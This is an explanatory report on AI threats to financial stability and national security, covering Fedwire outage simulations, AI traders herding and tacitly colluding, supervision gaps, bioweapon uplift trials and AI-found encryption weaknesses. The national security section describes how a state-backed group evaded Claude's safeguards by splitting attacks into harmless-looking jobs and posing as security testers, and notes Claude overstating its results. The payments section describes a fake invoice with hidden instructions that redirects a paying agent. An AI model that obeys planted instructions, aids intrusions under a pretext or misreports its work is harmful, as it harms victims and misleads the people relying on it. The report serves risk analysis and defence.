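These figures are invented, but they show why officials worry more about common weaknesses than about the defences of any single bank. If AI doubled every risk in the example, the chance of independent outages hitting five or more banks would be about 2 in 100,000, while a failure at the supplier would take down all ten once in 50 years on average. A flaw in widely used software has much the same effect as a shared supplier, even if each bank runs the software on its own computers.

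A bank that pays to search a widely used program thoroughly for flaws bears the whole cost, while every other user shares the benefit. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore expect firms to spend too little on finding and disclosing flaws, and see this as a reason for authorities to coordinate the work.

### How far could blocked payments spread?

The most detailed numbers come from Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who call their work a "pre-mortem" because it examines a disaster before it happens. They used 2018 payment records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day that year, and the five most active banks sent about half of it.

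For each day, the researchers supposed that an attack had left one of those five banks able to receive payments but unable to send any. Fedwire adds incoming money to a bank's account even if the bank's own computers are down, so the attacked bank accumulates cash. If it normally receives $100 billion and pays out $100 billion, the rest of the system ends the day $100 billion short. The researchers then recalculated every other bank's end-of-day balance at the Federal Reserve and counted a bank as impaired if its balance was far enough below its recent average.

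In the working paper, about 6% of the other banks were impaired on average, but they held 38% of bank assets, because the largest banks mostly pay one another. The estimated share of assets fell to 31% in the journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022). *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) repeated the exercise with data from 2020, when the pandemic threw markets into turmoil.

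| Scenario | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One of the five most active banks cannot pay for a day (2018) | Banks with 38% of other banks' assets are impaired; 31% in the journal version |
| The attacker picks the worst date for a particular large bank (2018) | Impairment is 38% greater than without such knowledge |
| A supplier to several large and medium-sized banks fails (2018) | Banks with 60% of assets are impaired |
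| The attack lasts five days (2018) | The average cash shortfall grows from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion |
| The attack lasts five days (2020) | The shortfall grows from $160 billion to about $1.5 trillion |
| The attack comes during the market turmoil of February and March 2020 | The impact is about 50% greater than in the rest of 2020 |

These estimates assume that the other banks keep making payments as usual. In simulations where they hoard cash instead, the number of impaired banks hardly rises, but far fewer payments go through. The withheld payments average nearly a day's US economic output, and in the journal version the total could exceed 2.5 times daily output. Businesses waiting for that money would be affected even if no bank failed.

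An attacker could also harm a large, well-defended bank through a flaw in software that only small banks use. On 9% of days, the researchers could find a group of American banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, whose failure to pay would impair at least one of the largest banks. When they included similarly small branches of foreign banks, they could find such a group on 72% of days.

An "impaired" bank has much less cash than usual, but it is not necessarily bankrupt and can normally borrow. If the missing payments turned into disputes and permanent losses, though, a bank near the worst end of the range (the 95th percentile of those affected) could lose 37% of its tier-1 capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first.

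The study assumes that an attack has succeeded, so it does not estimate how likely one is, and it does not cover AI. It is good evidence that payment stoppages would spread quickly from a large bank or supplier, and that the length of the outage matters a great deal. There is much less evidence on whether AI makes such an outage likely.

### Has a cyberattack ever caused a financial crisis?

Eisenbach and colleagues stated in January 2025 that no cyberattack had yet caused a systemic event, and the official warnings of 2026 are about what could happen.

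The shared-supplier problem has already occurred on a smaller scale. In March 2020 Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, suffered what seems to have been a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand money. It responded by disconnecting its own servers, which left some customers unable to use its payment services. Companies often have to cause part of an outage themselves when they don't know how far an intruder has got. An attack on ION Markets in 2023 disrupted some customers' ability to record and process trades in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, Kotidis and Schreft (2022) studied a real attack on an American service provider and saw the main effects that the payment model predicts.

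Payment systems can also fail without an attacker. Technical faults interrupted Britain's large-value payment system in 2023 and the euro area's in February 2025. Adrian and colleagues cite both interruptions as evidence that an operational problem can spread to important markets, but both systems recovered and no crisis followed.

Sceptics can fairly point out that the financial system has survived every attack so far, even though financial firms may face up to 300 times as many as other companies, according to a 2019 estimate from the Boston Consulting Group. Banks keep backups, rehearse for attacks and hold capital against operational losses. Central banks can also supply cash, as the Federal Reserve did in March 2020. The estimated impact of an attack began to fall that same week, because banks with more cash can better withstand a missing payment.

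Most attackers don't want to destroy the financial system. Criminals want victims who can pay, so a collapse would not help them. They could still cause one by accident, and a hostile state might cause one on purpose.

The record of past cyberattacks is reassuring about attacks on one bank or supplier at a time, but it is much weaker evidence about an attack on many banks at once, because there hasn't been one. Past attackers needed skilled people for each intrusion, and the shortage of such people gave banks protection that their own defences did not. If AI removes that shortage, past attacks will be a poorer guide to future ones.

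Backups also have limits. A backup system that runs the same software probably has the same flaw, so a bank must patch the backup before switching to it. If an intruder has been altering records for months, the backups may contain the altered records too. A backup that takes three days to restore is little help with payments due the same day. Central bank money can support the banks waiting for those payments, but the bank that can't send them still has to repair its computers.

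In July the Bank of England said in its Financial Stability Report that firms and authorities should revisit whether "current deep cyber recovery capabilities" are still sufficient and how resilient important technology suppliers are (quoted in MLex, 2026).

### What the authorities now think

On 31 August the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a letter from its chair, Bailey, to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20. He warned that frontier AI may be able to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the whole market, according to the FSB's page for the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that Bailey was particularly concerned that many firms depend on a few suppliers. He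 asked financial firms and technology companies to prepare for disruption at several firms at once.

In the Financial Stability Board's (2026) summary of the letter, the phrase "most immediate concern" appears in a passage about frontier AI and seems to rank cyber risk first among that technology's dangers. Bailey also warned about government debt, private credit and investors' use of borrowed money, and the summary does not rank these below cyberattacks. Some headlines made the letter sound more alarming. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* described AI-related cyber risk as the most immediate concern facing the global financial system.

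The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has grown more worried over the year. In September it said that recent incidents in which AI models broke out of tests reinforced its call for firms to prepare for AI-related cyber and operational risks, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. A record number of respondents to the Bank's systemic risk survey mentioned AI, though The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* suggests that falling AI share prices accounted for much of the Bank's concern that month. The committee still thought British banks had enough capital to withstand shocks.

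In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee now judges that more capable AI agents and open-weight models are making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It also judges that firms are becoming more interconnected because they rely on common technologies and suppliers. The report notes that the British financial system has so far been resilient.

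Central banks in the euro area have drawn similar conclusions, though with some doubts about Mythos itself. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in April that the model could be very harmful in the wrong hands and that there was no adequate framework for governing such systems. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) argues that even if Mythos proved little better than its rivals, it would continue the steady improvement of attackers' tools, and that several such models are likely to arrive and would spread those tools widely.

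These institutions agree more about the danger than the remedy. The IMF doubts that restricting access to a few models can replace lasting defences, and mainly emphasises limiting how far an intruder can get and recovering quickly. Bailey also asks for quick recovery in his letter, but he asks governments to support the safe release of models as a priority too. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that the operators of major payment and trading systems could help test new models before release. Those operators know which of their systems would do the most harm if they failed, while a general testing institute may not.

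## What risks come from AI inside finance, and who tests the banks?

AI can also disturb the financial system without any attacker, because banks, investors and customers use it. The danger depends partly on how much they let it do. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of financial firms, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the main results. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used AI agents to support decisions that people still made, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, about 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

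The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important work still limited. Most evidence about AI's wider effects on finance therefore comes from theory and simulations.

### Many firms, one model

A shared model can create the same problem as a shared supplier, because all the banks that rely on it may make the same mistake at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts a formula banks use for bad loans. The expected harm from an agent is the chance of a harmful action, multiplied by its severity and by how far the damage reaches. If every bank uses the same model, adding more banks does not dilute this risk.

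Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve System, conclude that monitoring comes too late to stop irreversible harm, so dependence on any single model has to be limited in advance. Their proof assumes that nobody can review an irreversible action before it happens. A bank that held every large payment until a person approved it would not fit that assumption, but its payments would be slower. The paper explains how a shared flaw could spread, but its numbers are illustrative and don't estimate how likely such a flaw is.

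Banks could try to protect themselves by buying models from different companies, but that helps only if the models behave differently. To measure this, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, five times each. They then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to a gap between the price and the asset's true value. This left the model's own leaning, such as a tendency to sell after a bad week.

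Unrelated leanings mostly cancel out in a large market, while shared ones add up. The paper expresses this as a formula for the variance of the average leaning, which measures how far it swings:

variance = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance for a single trader and ρ is the average correlation between traders. The first part shrinks as traders join the market, but the second part stays the same. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and the second part was 0.010. Eight models together would therefore have a variance of about 0.011, compared with about 0.003 for eight independent ones.

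More capable models were also more alike, and having the same developer made no clear difference. The evidence is modest, since seven models make only 21 pairs, but it suggests that switching between leading suppliers protects a bank less than it might expect.

### Do AI traders follow the herd?

In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Herding means investors set aside what they know and copy others. If enough of them do it, prices can rise or fall a long way for no good reason.

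The Federal Reserve's own researchers found less herding than this warning might suggest. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory experiments with language models in place of people. In these experiments, participants take turns. Each gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and decides whether to trade. The models followed their own hint in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for people. They ignored it to follow the crowd in 0% to 9% of cases, compared with about 20% for people.

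Hansen and Lee could still lead the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit in situations where copying others was the rational choice. The models also showed some human biases. Even so, the study is evidence that AI advice might produce fewer of the bubbles that form when investors copy one another.

The experiment provides less evidence about traders who act alike without copying each other. Each participant had a separate hint, whereas real AI traders may read the same news and interpret it the same way. They would then all sell at once even if none of them watched the others.

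Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random. As they replaced more of these with AI traders, the price followed the true value more closely. With only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value was 1.3 to 2.1 points, depending on the model.

The researchers then gave every AI trader the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the asset's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In an all-AI market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three models tested had done so every time with neutral comments.

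The test was harsh, since real traders rarely all read the same eight false statements. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how readily they follow instructions. The models were also well behind the best of late 2026. But the experiment shows that the same similarity can steady or upset a market, depending on whether the information the traders share is correct.

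Some of the danger may come from the automated rules around the models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates wealthy customers advised by agents built on a few models. Each agent regularly checks whether its customer's investments have become too risky. If the agents all sell at the same threshold, the first sales push prices down, which makes other portfolios look riskier and triggers more sales. In the simulation, varying the automated rules reduced market-wide selling, but mixing model suppliers did not. The paper presents this as a qualification to Nagaraj and Lee's advice, since a regulator who only limited each model's market share could leave the problem in place.

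Researchers do not yet know how these results carry over to real markets. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the research, found no studies of how large numbers of trading agents affect a market. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which tested language models in simulated asset markets, concluded that it is hard to know whether markets that include them will form bubbles. The Bank of England is now working with the Bank for International Settlements to simulate AI portfolio managers, in a project called Logos.

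Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that AI trading agents might need new regulation because they could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. The Bank was also exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). But a switch that stopped AI traders from selling would also stop them from buying, so prices could fall further if they had become important buyers.

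### Collusion without an agreement

Traders can also make more money if they all trade less. Suppose two traders privately know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and every 100 shares they buy push the price up by $1. If they compete, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises to about $106.67, and each makes about $1,111. If each buys only 250, the price rises to $105 and each makes $1,250. But either could then buy 375 instead and make about $1,406 at the other's expense, so this restraint normally breaks down.

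Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that AI traders can learn this restraint without being told to cooperate and without communicating. The traders kept making more profit than competition would allow. They were simple Q-learning programs rather than language models. Each program kept a score for each action in each situation and updated it after seeing the profit. Yang's (2025) slides on the paper describe the setting as an endlessly repeated version of a standard economic model of trading on private information.

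The researchers identify two ways this happens: a threat of punishment and biased learning. In the first, the programs trade cautiously until the price suggests that one of them has traded aggressively. They then all trade aggressively for a while, which makes breaking from the cautious strategy unprofitable. In the second, a program may try an aggressive trade, lose money through bad luck and give the action such a low score that it never tries it again. If all the programs learn this way, they all become too cautious.

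The second mechanism matters for regulators because similar programs can produce it without a clever strategy. In either case, the traders gain by keeping their information out of the price. The price then stays too low after good news and too high after bad news, which costs other investors money.

The columnist Brown objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that collusion means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. This is a fair complaint about the word, but other investors still bear the cost. The lack of an agreement may also make the problem harder to deal with, because competition cases usually depend on finding one. An October 2023 version of the Wharton paper noted that the programs could collude without the explicit coordination that antitrust rules prohibit.

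It is unknown whether AI traders collude in real markets. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, said in November that autonomous trading agents could collude. Testers could check one model for collusion by having copies of it trade with each other, but finding none would not rule out collusion between that model and a competitor's.

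### Payments, fraud and deposit runs

An AI agent that pays bills can send money to the wrong person, for example if it reads a fake invoice with hidden instructions to pay a new account. The payment would come from the customer's own software with the customer's permission, so the bank might see nothing unusual. Business Quarter reports that some financial firms have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. The Financial Policy Committee says it is still unclear who is liable and who should compensate the customer when an agent's transaction goes wrong. To settle such a dispute, a bank would need to know which system started the payment, whom it represented and what it had permission to do.

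Criminals also use AI to impersonate people. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the company's finance chief and other colleagues were AI-generated fakes. That fraud hurt one company, but a convincing fake of a central banker or a bank's chief executive could do wider damage if investors or AI traders believed it. According to Dina (2026), in *'Not everybody always wins'*, fake images of Andrew Bailey fighting the politician Nigel Farage spread on X in June 2026, and Bailey said the Bank had struggled to trace their source. A false statement about a bank's solvency would be just as hard to trace.

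AI agents could also make bank runs faster. Many people leave savings in an account for years because moving them is a nuisance, and banks rely on this when they make long-term loans. Agents would remove that inconvenience. An agent told to keep savings safe and earning good interest could move them as soon as it read a worrying report about the bank, even in the middle of the night, and thousands of other agents might do the same. The Financial Policy Committee warns that this could leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent is doing what its owner wants.

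Bank runs have already become very fast without AI agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, helped by online banking and social media. Most of that bank's deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit. An agent that took deposit insurance into account might leave smaller savings where they were, which would make some runs weaker. Nobody can yet say which effect would be larger, because few customers have given an agent this kind of control.

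### Borrowing and share prices

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* also describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble in one place is increasingly likely to spread.

The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice last year's total and about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies. The industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that the hyperscalers' total financial exposure has passed $4 trillion.

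In "circular" financing, companies in the industry fund one another. If a chipmaker guarantees the debts of a company that buys its chips, the sale looks like ordinary demand. But if the buyer fails, the chipmaker loses a customer and must also pay the debts. Business Standard mentions concern that Nvidia, which backs other AI companies in this way, has become central to such a network.

Share prices add to the risk. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank thought share prices still looked "stretched" despite sharp recent falls, and that they depended heavily on AI companies earning the profits investors expect. The damage so far is small, and the Bank found that trouble had spread little between markets. On the same day, it set out plans to cut British lenders' capital requirements by another 0.3 percentage points,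 which suggests that it did not expect a crash to overwhelm them.

Testing models would not reduce this risk. A model could pass every safety test and still earn less than its developer's lenders expected. A bad test result that delayed an important release could even bring forward the fall in share prices that the Bank fears.

### What supervisors already require

Banks had to check their models long before they used language models. American guidance from 2011 set a widely copied pattern for model validation, in which people who did not build the model examine the reasoning behind it, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it while the bank uses it. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its own principles for managing model risk since May 2024.

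These methods suit a formula for loan decisions because the bank knows what data went into it, can see how much weight it gives to income or missed payments, and gets the same answer whenever it enters the same figures. The bank has none of these advantages with a language model from an outside developer. It can still test the model on a thousand old complaints, but it can examine only the replies.

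In February 2026 the US Treasury released a risk management framework for AI in financial services, adapted from a general framework published by NIST, the American standards agency. It lists controls that firms can choose from based on how far they have adopted AI. The framework is voluntary, so it creates no new duty to test, but it gives examiners and banks a common vocabulary.

Penetration tests are stricter. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by authorities to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Specialists first study who might attack the firm and how. Testers then attack its live systems for at least 12 weeks, while only a few people at the firm know it is a test. The firm must fix the weaknesses, and the authority confirms that the test met the rules. The Bank of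 England's CBEST scheme, which dates from 2014, works in much the same way for the firms most important to the British financial system.

| Test | What it examines | Who carries it out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model validation | A bank's use of a model for a particular job | Bank staff or consultants who did not build the model | How an outside developer trained the model |
| DORA penetration test | A firm's live systems, staff and response | Mostly outside testers | How many firms would fail together |
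| CBEST | Live systems behind a firm's important services | Accredited outside companies | How many firms would fail together |
| Pre-deployment testing | The frontier model | Its developer or a government institute | How a particular bank will use the model |

The three-year cycle looks slow for AI. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that pace continued, models could complete tasks about 200 times as long by a firm's next test. Penetration tests also imitate attackers that specialists already know about, so a test may miss methods that only a newer model would find.

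### The British reviews of September 2026

On 2 September the FCA published lessons from firms using or preparing for frontier models in cyber defence. Like open-source maintainers, the firms struggled to keep up with the flaws that models found. Experts discarded a large share of the findings, but the rest still put pressure on engineers and on the procedures for changing important systems.

Models could also combine several flaws with low severity ratings into a route through a firm's defences, so some firms had begun to judge urgency by which services an attacker could disrupt instead of relying on the ratings. The FCA's evidence consists of firms' own reports, without figures, so it helps identify problems but cannot show how common they are.

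The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), published the same day, described the "harness", the tools, data, checks and permissions that surround a model. A bank can use the harness to control which code the model sees, keep the model away from live systems and require a person to approve its actions. It can also have several agents check one another's findings before an engineer reviews them. Firms told both institutions that the harness affected results at least as much as the choice of model.

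A model with more information about a bank's systems finds more of the flaws that matter, but an attacker who took over the model or its harness would get the same information. The Bank also reported that some AI scanning tools have "black-box characteristics" and may use several models behind the scenes. A bank that buys such a tool might therefore not know which models it depends on.

Neither publication created new rules. Nikesh Shah, a compliance manager quoted by Mondaq, expects supervisors to become stricter and thinks they are already forming a view of good and bad practice. The trade body UK Finance (2026) notes that the Bank and the PRA plan to consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risks, which could turn some of this advice into requirements.

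### What banks and their supervisors cannot reach

Supervisors can make a bank test how it uses a model, limit what the model may do, and stop using it, but they cannot use the bank to find out what the developer trained the model on or to make the developer change the model. A single bank has little bargaining power with a developer that has millions of customers. The developer may also update the model after the bank has validated it, so the bank must either test it again or risk missing an important change.

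DORA lets European authorities directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to finance, and Britain has created a similar power. This oversight mainly concerns whether a supplier's services are secure and reliable, so a model that was secure and always available could satisfy regulators even if it gave every bank the same bad advice.

Government testing of frontier models could fill part of this gap, especially by checking for hacking ability or a tendency to exceed instructions. It would help less with herding and collusion, which depend on how many traders use similar models, what information they use and which rules apply to them. Ross and colleagues argue that no evaluation of an individual model can detect these effects. Regulators would need simulations of whole markets and information about which firms use which models.

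Bailey nevertheless wants to start with the models. In an essay on 30 September, he argued that society should keep the ability to intervene in frontier AI but should not start with regulation. Dina reports that he proposed rigorous testing of new models, and that regulators could gradually turn the results into standards for the financial system. In November he added that countries should cooperate more on testing models before and after release, mentioning China in particular.

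Supervisors also need enough staff to use their powers. In a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 3 June 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that the administration was weakening bank supervision as AI made cyberattacks more dangerous. She cited press reports that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30% and that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had lost almost a third of its workforce. CISA scans banks' internet-facing systems and tells them about any flaws it finds.

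Warren also objected to a proposed rule on when examiners can act against "unsafe or unsound" practices. The proposal accepts that poor cybersecurity can be an unsafe practice, but a cyber weakness would count only if it was likely to cause material financial harm to the bank. She argued that examiners may be unable to show this for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, as is the case for most of the flaws AI is now finding. Warren has long criticised bank deregulation, but her point about evidence holds even for those who support it. She asked the Treasury whether it had reviewed the rules on penetration testing and what it was doing to protect banks from zero-days.

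Most small banks also had to wait for Claude Fable 5, which is more restricted than Mythos Preview, the model JPMorganChase had early access to. Fable 5's safeguards can hinder defenders, because checking whether a flaw is serious often means trying to exploit it. Supervisors could press for wider access to the unrestricted models, but a small bank may not have the engineers to build a harness or fix the flaws a model finds. It could instead buy a complete service from an outside company, but if hundreds of small banks chose the same service, they would share another supplier.

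## What is the national security case?

Security agencies worry about many of the same hackers as banks do, but also about weapons, secret communications and rival states. The important measure for each threat is uplift, the difference between what people can do with AI and what they could do without it. A model may give a lot of uplift by doing a week of skilled work overnight, even if every step is in a textbook, but it gives none by reciting a dangerous fact to someone who could have found it in a library.

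### Hacking by states and criminals

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

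The attackers got round Claude's safeguards in two ways. Their software cut each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying out a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so each job looked harmless on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The percentage measures the amount of work rather than its importance. People still chose the targets, decided when to attack and approved what to steal.

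Only a "handful" of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check them. The attackers mostly used free, publicly available hacking tools. AI therefore mainly reduced the manpower needed. A state with skilled hackers could already attack such targets, but AI let a few people run many attacks at once.

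Outsiders had reason to be cautious about this account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders, which several security researchers complained about. The company also sells AI for cyber defence. But it could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do, and it had little to gain from admitting that they had fooled its product. The campaign seems well supported, but the 80% to 90% figure is a rough estimate that nobody else has confirmed.

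AI can make a bigger difference for less skilled criminals. In February 2026, Amazon's security team described a Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical ability who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker relied on exposed login pages and weak passwords, and usually moved on when a network was well defended. Ordinary precautions would have stopped most of these break-ins, but without AI such an attacker would probably have reached far fewer victims.

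In October 2026 CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The number of countries is a poor measure of how serious the attacks were. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so hackers can run the models privately, without an account that DeepSeek could ban. Anthropic, by contrast, could cut off the espionage group after detecting it.

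Companies that investigate attacks see only some of them. Anthropic can watch for misuse of Claude but not of rival models, and attackers who avoid detection go unreported. Malpedia, an online library of research on malicious software, lists 37 codes for separate groups or operations under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. The codes alone don't show how many involved hacking or how many succeeded.

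### Biological and chemical weapons

Researchers can measure uplift in biology with a controlled trial. They randomly split people into two groups and set both the same task. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use an AI model. The task is a written plan or harmless laboratory work that needs skills similar to those used to make a weapon, so no participant has to make one.

OpenAI published an early trial in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The written answers of experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy than those of experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

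Later models helped more with written work. In a trial Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it, though the groups were small. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one difficult virology lab task.

Someone with a good plan still needs the skill to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices did the laboratory work themselves. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

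This result is only partly reassuring. The trial had just nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's.

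Developers have acted before firmer evidence was available. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. So when a developer says a model has reached a threshold, it may mean only that the company can't show the model is below it.

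Written tests are weaker evidence than trials. *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese, notes that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, above a human average of 22.6%. The score shows that the model knows some virology, but not that it would help someone do anything new.

Most of the published trials concern biology, so there is even less evidence about chemical weapons. Small groups with some training would probably gain most from AI help with either kind of weapon, since a state with a weapons programme already has experts. The case for testing models for these risks rests less on proof that AI helps people build such weapons than on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

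### Encryption

When a customer opens a banking app, the phone and the bank agree on a secret key over a connection that others may be watching. The key stays secret only because an eavesdropper would have to solve a very hard mathematical problem to find it. The two most common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. NIST has therefore adopted "post-quantum" standards. Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

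AI has begun to find weaknesses in cryptographic systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal Claude model, including a new quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind NIST's standards.

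The attack matters because the number of steps it takes grows more slowly with the size of the problem than the best old attack's does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old attack on a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ n)². The new attack then takes far more steps than the old one at n = 256 (2¹²⁸⁰ compared with 2²⁵⁶) but far fewer at n = 4,096 (2²⁸⁸⁰ compared with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶), although nobody could run either attack at these sizes.

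ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by combining more components, so they stay at a size where the new attack is slower. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether improvements will reduce the computation it needs at the sizes people use. It advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far less effort. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

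A separate discovery caused more alarm. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A US official said the warning did not concern Anthropic's published work, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

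Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told reporters the next day that the discovery was new and valid. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so the British confirmation is not fully independent.

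*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several theories about the discovery. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that it may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA are affected. But the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch, which suggests that its officials don't think large RSA keys are in immediate danger. No one has publicly confirmed any of these theories.

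A broken encryption system threatens banks and governments in two ways. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a way to break the encryption. This matters most for information that stays sensitive for years, such as diplomatic messages or customers' fingerprints, and less for a bank's payment instruction, which may be worthless to a spy a week later. An attacker who can break digital signatures could also impersonate someone else, and a forged payment instruction could cause large losses on the day it arrives.

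The official deadlines are still years away. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Britain also wants the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. NIST plans to retire older standards faster but has given no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

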